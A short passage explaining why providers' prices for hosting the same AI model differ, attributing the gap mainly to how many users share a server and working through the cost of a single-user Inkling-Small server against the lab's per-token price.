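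Hosts' prices for the model vary nearly threefold. The number of active parameters can't explain this, because the arithmetic per token is the same whichever company runs the model. ModelIndex also lists a free version, though running it costs money. Hosts may cut prices to attract customers, and some may have cheaper hardware or keep their servers busier.

The number of users sharing a server affects cost the most. Someone using Hugging Face's Inkling-Small server alone pays about $44 per million output tokens, while the lab sells that model's output for $1.20 per million. To cover the server's cost from output sales alone at the lab's price, a host would need about 37 times the single-user throughput, and any idle capacity raises that figure.
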